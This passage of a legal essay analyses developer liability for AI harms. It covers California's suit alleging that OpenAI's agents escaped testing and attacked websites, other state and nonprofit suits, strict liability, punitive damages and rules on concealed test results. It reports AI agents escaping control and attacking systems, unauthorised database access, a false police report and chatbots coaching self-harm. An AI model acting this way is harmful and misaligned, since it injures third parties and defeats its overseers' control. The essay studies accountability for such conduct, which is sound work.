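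A failure-to-warn claim fits the case less well. A warning would not have deterred the attacker. It might have led the hospital to strengthen its defences, but the patients would then have to prove how the hospital's security staff would have responded, which requires the same kind of guess as proving how the regulator would have responded.

### California's case against OpenAI

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something the whole community is entitled to, such as safe roads or clean water.

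California alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and with constant oversight. According to the complaint, OpenAI instead deliberately left out or removed safeguards during experiments, broke its own policies, and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports that the state also accuses the company of failing to set up the continuous monitoring its own safety framework called for.

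To win on deception, the state has to show that the statements were likely to mislead the public. It doesn't have to show that they caused the attack or that anyone relied on them, although the smoker's family in *Prentice* did have to prove reliance. OpenAI's best defence is probably that some of its assurances were too general to be false. That could work for a statement that safety matters to the company, but a promise of constant oversight is specific enough to check, and a published failure rate of "1 in 100" would be even more specific.

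The penalties are hard to predict because they depend on how a court counts violations. The state wants $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, according to Headwaters Wire. If a court counted one violation for each of the 80 or so times OpenAI allegedly lost control of its agents, the total would be about $400,000, which is trivial for the company. But courts can count misleading communications instead. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, at $1,250 per violation, for misleading doctors and patients about the risks of pelvic mesh implants.

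None of that money compensates the injured people. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the state is seeking monetary damages, but the complaint's title lists only abatement, an injunction, civil penalties and other equitable relief. If the attorney general brought the same case against the hospital's developer, the patients would still need their own lawsuit, though they might be able to use documents the state had obtained.

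The nuisance claim requires proof of causation, most of which is easy because OpenAI's own agents carried out the attack. It is harder to show a continuing interference with a public right. The state argues that anything connected to the internet could be at risk the next time OpenAI loses control. OpenAI could reply that separate incidents, mostly affecting particular organisations, are not a single public nuisance, or that it has already dealt with the danger. On the second point, the state alleges that OpenAI paused training its most capable models only from 25 September to 1 October.

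In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeal court accepted a broad nuisance claim and held paint companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes when they knew it was dangerous. The companies had to pay towards making homes safe, and the government did not have to identify whose paint was in which house. That precedent would help a plaintiff suing a developer that advertised safeguards it knew to be weak. It may be harder to apply to a cyberattack that has ended, because the lead was still in the homes and could be removed, while the attack may leave nothing to remove.

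### What OpenAI allegedly withheld, and its answer

The complaint also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. The attorney general served a subpoena on 30 September. OpenAI allegedly responded with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to detail "the full universe of incidents". Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, describes the obstruction claim as central to the case.

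This alleged concealment came after the July attack, so it can't have caused that attack. It could matter to the victim of a later attack that exploited the same weakness. That victim would have to show what the attorney general would have done with the missing details. The state sued 47 days after the subpoena even without those details, which is some evidence. But by then officials were reacting to a famous incident, and an attorney general can only ask a judge to restrain a company.

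An OpenAI spokesperson said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. The claim about other labs does not answer the deception claim, because rivals' problems don't make OpenAI's statements about its own testing true. It may even hurt the company, since a danger that every lab has identified is foreseeable. It is a better argument about the remedy, because an order that stopped only OpenAI's experiments would leave the public exposed to other labs' experiments.

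### Other lawsuits and the federal inquiry

Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 1 June, is closer to a case about hidden evaluation results. The state's attorney general accused the company of suppressing internal safety warnings, Fortune (2026) reported. The claims include deceptive practices, negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). The *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) also tries to hold the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable, alleging that he chose which ChatGPT features went into production. If Florida can prove that, the company could not easily blame an uninformed junior employee, as Boeing's pilot blamed the engineers.

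In September, Florida also requested an order barring OpenAI from building new models without outside oversight. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reported in mid-November that the request was still pending. It also reported that eight more states had sued OpenAI in October over conversations in which ChatGPT allegedly coached users to harm themselves or others.

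On 12 November, four nonprofits (Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI) sued five companies to stop them from developing the most advanced models. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites incidents such as unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. It also relies on executives' public warnings. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the complaint quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, putting the risk that AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25 percent.

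These plaintiffs don't need to prove that the companies concealed anything or caused a past injury, although private parties suing under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property. Their case is hard because they want a judge to decide whether frontier development should stop. No American regulator has the power to decide that, and a judge may well think the decision belongs to a legislature.

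Companies could also be held liable for slowing down together. In a private antitrust suit from September, AI users in Florida and California accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google of illegally agreeing to do so, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. Their claim is about lost competition, so they don't have to prove anything about safety. If it succeeds, companies that learn of an alarming test result will have to be careful about agreeing on a joint response, though each could still delay its own model.

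The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces a federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, is also investigating. Bot Mutiny, citing Axios, notes that the commission demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October. To prove deception, the commission must show that a claim was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to their choices. A developer that advertised the "1 in 100" figure could violate the ban even if nobody attacked a hospital. But the ban protects customers, so it would do little for patients who had never used the model.

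### Strict liability for dangerous activities

People who use explosives generally have to pay for the damage they cause, even if they were careful. If courts applied the same rule to advanced AI, the hospital's patients would not have to prove that the developer was careless or that it hid anything.

The Third Restatement sets two conditions for this kind of strict liability. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. The hospital attack does not fit the first condition well, because the attacker was not taking reasonable care. An experiment in which agents escape by themselves fits better, if it threatens physical harm. The second condition probably rules out strict liability for ordinary chatbots, which many people use, but not for training frontier models, which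 only a few companies do.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts should treat training and deploying advanced AI as abnormally dangerous. Weil is more concerned about harm that would bankrupt the developer or destroy the courts, so that no lawsuit could compensate for it. Weil would therefore have courts add punitive damages in cases where a smaller harm could have become a catastrophe, even if the developer had not acted maliciously.

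Suppose a release has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss is $100 million, which the developer would never pay in full. If the release also has a 50 percent chance of causing a smaller accident of the same kind, a court could add $200 million to the damages for that accident. The developer would then pay an extra $100 million on average, covering the catastrophic risk before any catastrophe happened.

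American constitutional law is a serious obstacle to punitive damages this large. If the smaller accident caused $10 million in harm, the punitive damages would be 20 times the compensation. The Supreme Court wrote in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards above a single-digit ratio would be acceptable, and in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) it barred juries from punishing a defendant directly for harming people outside the lawsuit. Weil's supporters can point to *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), where the court considered a scheme's potential harm as well as its actual harm.

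Another weakness is that nobody can say whether the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million, and the second figure would reduce the $200 million to $2 million. Ball's worry about juries without expertise setting the rules for AI is especially relevant here. A court would also have to decide which accidents resemble the feared catastrophe. For example, a criminal's attack on a hospital is little evidence of whether AI agents might escape human control compared with the Hugging Face intrusion.

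Punitive damages are easier to argue for when a developer has hidden a test result, because California already allows them for fraud or malice. The patients could rely on that rule without Weil's formula, but they would first have to win compensation.

### Compensation for losing an informed choice

Berger and Twerski (2005), in *Uncertainty and Informed Choice*, propose compensating people for a hidden risk even if they can't prove that it caused their illness. One of their examples is Parlodel, a drug that stopped women from producing milk after childbirth. Some women who took it had strokes, but most courts found the evidence of a causal link too weak. When one patient's doctor asked about strokes, a sales representative said that they were no more common among users. The representative did not mention that the FDA had asked the company to stop selling the drug for this purpose, or that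 the company had refused.

The FDA had concluded that no drug worked better for this purpose than aspirin and breast support. So almost any woman would have refused Parlodel if she had known it might cause a stroke, whether or not it did. Berger and Twerski would let a patient sue if a company negligently failed to disclose an important risk and she then suffered the harm it should have warned about. She would recover damages for the anguish of having lost the choice, not for the stroke. Evidence too weak to prove causation, such as animal studies and doctors' reports, could still show that the risk was worth disclosing. A court could also consider whether the company had deliberately hidden information.

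They base this on *Canesi v. Wilson*, decided by New Jersey's highest court in 1999. A doctor wrongly told a woman that she was not pregnant and prescribed a drug whose warning mentioned birth defects. Her child was born with shortened limbs. She couldn't prove that the drug caused this, but the court let her seek damages because the doctors' silence had cost her the choice of ending the pregnancy.

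*Canesi* differs in an important way from Berger and Twerski's proposal, although they call the comparison almost exact. If the doctors in *Canesi* had told the truth, the woman could have avoided raising a disabled child, whatever had caused the disability, but a woman who refused Parlodel might have had the same stroke anyway. Courts have also been wary of claims for distress. In *Metro-North v. Buckley* (1997), the US Supreme Court refused to compensate a healthy worker for fear of asbestos disease, although Berger and Twerski answer that their claimants are already injured.

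Their proposal would do little for the hospital's patients. It removes the need to prove that the product caused the injury, but relies on the person's own decision being easy to predict. The patients had no decision to make, and they struggle to prove what the regulator would have decided. The proposal suits chatbot users better. Suppose a company hid a test showing that its companion chatbot encouraged vulnerable teenagers to harm themselves. The parents of an injured teenager could show that they would never have allowed the chatbot at home had they known about the test, even if doctors disagreed about what had caused the injury.

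### Whether punishing concealment discourages testing

Rane objects that tying liability to foreseeability discourages testing. The same objection applies to punishing concealment, because a developer that never tests has no results to hide.

Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a model has a flaw that would cause $10 million in harm. A test costs $100,000, and repairing the flaw costs $500,000. Testing the model and repairing any flaw costs $200,000 on average and prevents $2 million in expected harm. But if the developer is liable only for dangers it knew about, it pays nothing by not testing, so testing makes it $200,000 worse off. Under strict liability, it would expect to pay $2 million if it didn't test, so testing saves it $1.8 million on average.

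Strict liability therefore answers the objection well where victims can prove that the model caused their injuries, but where they usually can't, the developer can still expect to avoid paying. Ordinary negligence law also helps because a company can be liable for dangers it should have discovered, but the victim must show that a reasonable test would have found the flaw.

Berger and Twerski mention a proposal by Wendy Wagner that goes further, under which courts would presume that an insufficiently tested product caused the plaintiff's harm. Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, shows the risk. The mother who brought the first lawsuit complained that its maker had never tested it on higher animals, although the company knew from the thalidomide disaster that such tests mattered. Courts overwhelmingly found the evidence that Bendectin caused birth defects too uncertain. Among the children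 of millions of users, many birth defects would have occurred without the drug, and the company might have had to pay for them if courts had applied Wagner's presumption and found the testing insufficient.

Legislators can instead require testing. Signatories to the EU's code must already assess the risk of cyberattack, while California lets developers decide how thoroughly to test. Experience with drugs shows that testing before release isn't enough. Berger and Twerski explain that trials before approval were too small and too short to detect rare or delayed effects, and that the FDA could not order more research afterwards. Congress gave it that power in 2007. A duty to test AI models should likewise continue after release, especially since users keep finding new ways around safeguards.

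Protecting companies that report honestly is another way to encourage testing. In American aviation, NASA has collected confidential safety reports since 1976, and the FAA normally waives penalties for an unintentional violation that the pilot reports within ten days. The scheme doesn't cover crimes or accidents. A similar rule for AI could stop regulators from fining a developer over a bad result that it promptly disclosed, without protecting a developer that falsified a result by changing "12" to "1". The rule should not block claims by injured people, because otherwise a developer could disclose a serious flaw, leave it unrepaired and pay nothing.

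Courts can also treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court did so where a company believed that a fact was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A message such as "don't run the cyber tests before launch, we won't like the answer" would probably be enough to show this. The rule would not cover a developer that never thought about cyberattacks.

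Evidence from drug companies suggests that lawsuits can encourage research as well as discourage it. Many of the studies that decided the Bendectin cases began in response to the litigation, and their number and quality increased greatly between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s. But those studies came after millions of women had taken the drug. They also helped the company, and a company that expects unfavorable results has much less reason to pay for a study.

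Drug companies also kept many unfavourable trials unpublished, which led the major medical journals to demand public registers of trials. A register of AI evaluations could work the same way, by requiring developers to list each test before running it. The hospital's developer would then have left an obvious gap if it had submitted only its easy trials. It could still have written "1" where the answer was 12, unless an outside tester held a copy of the results.
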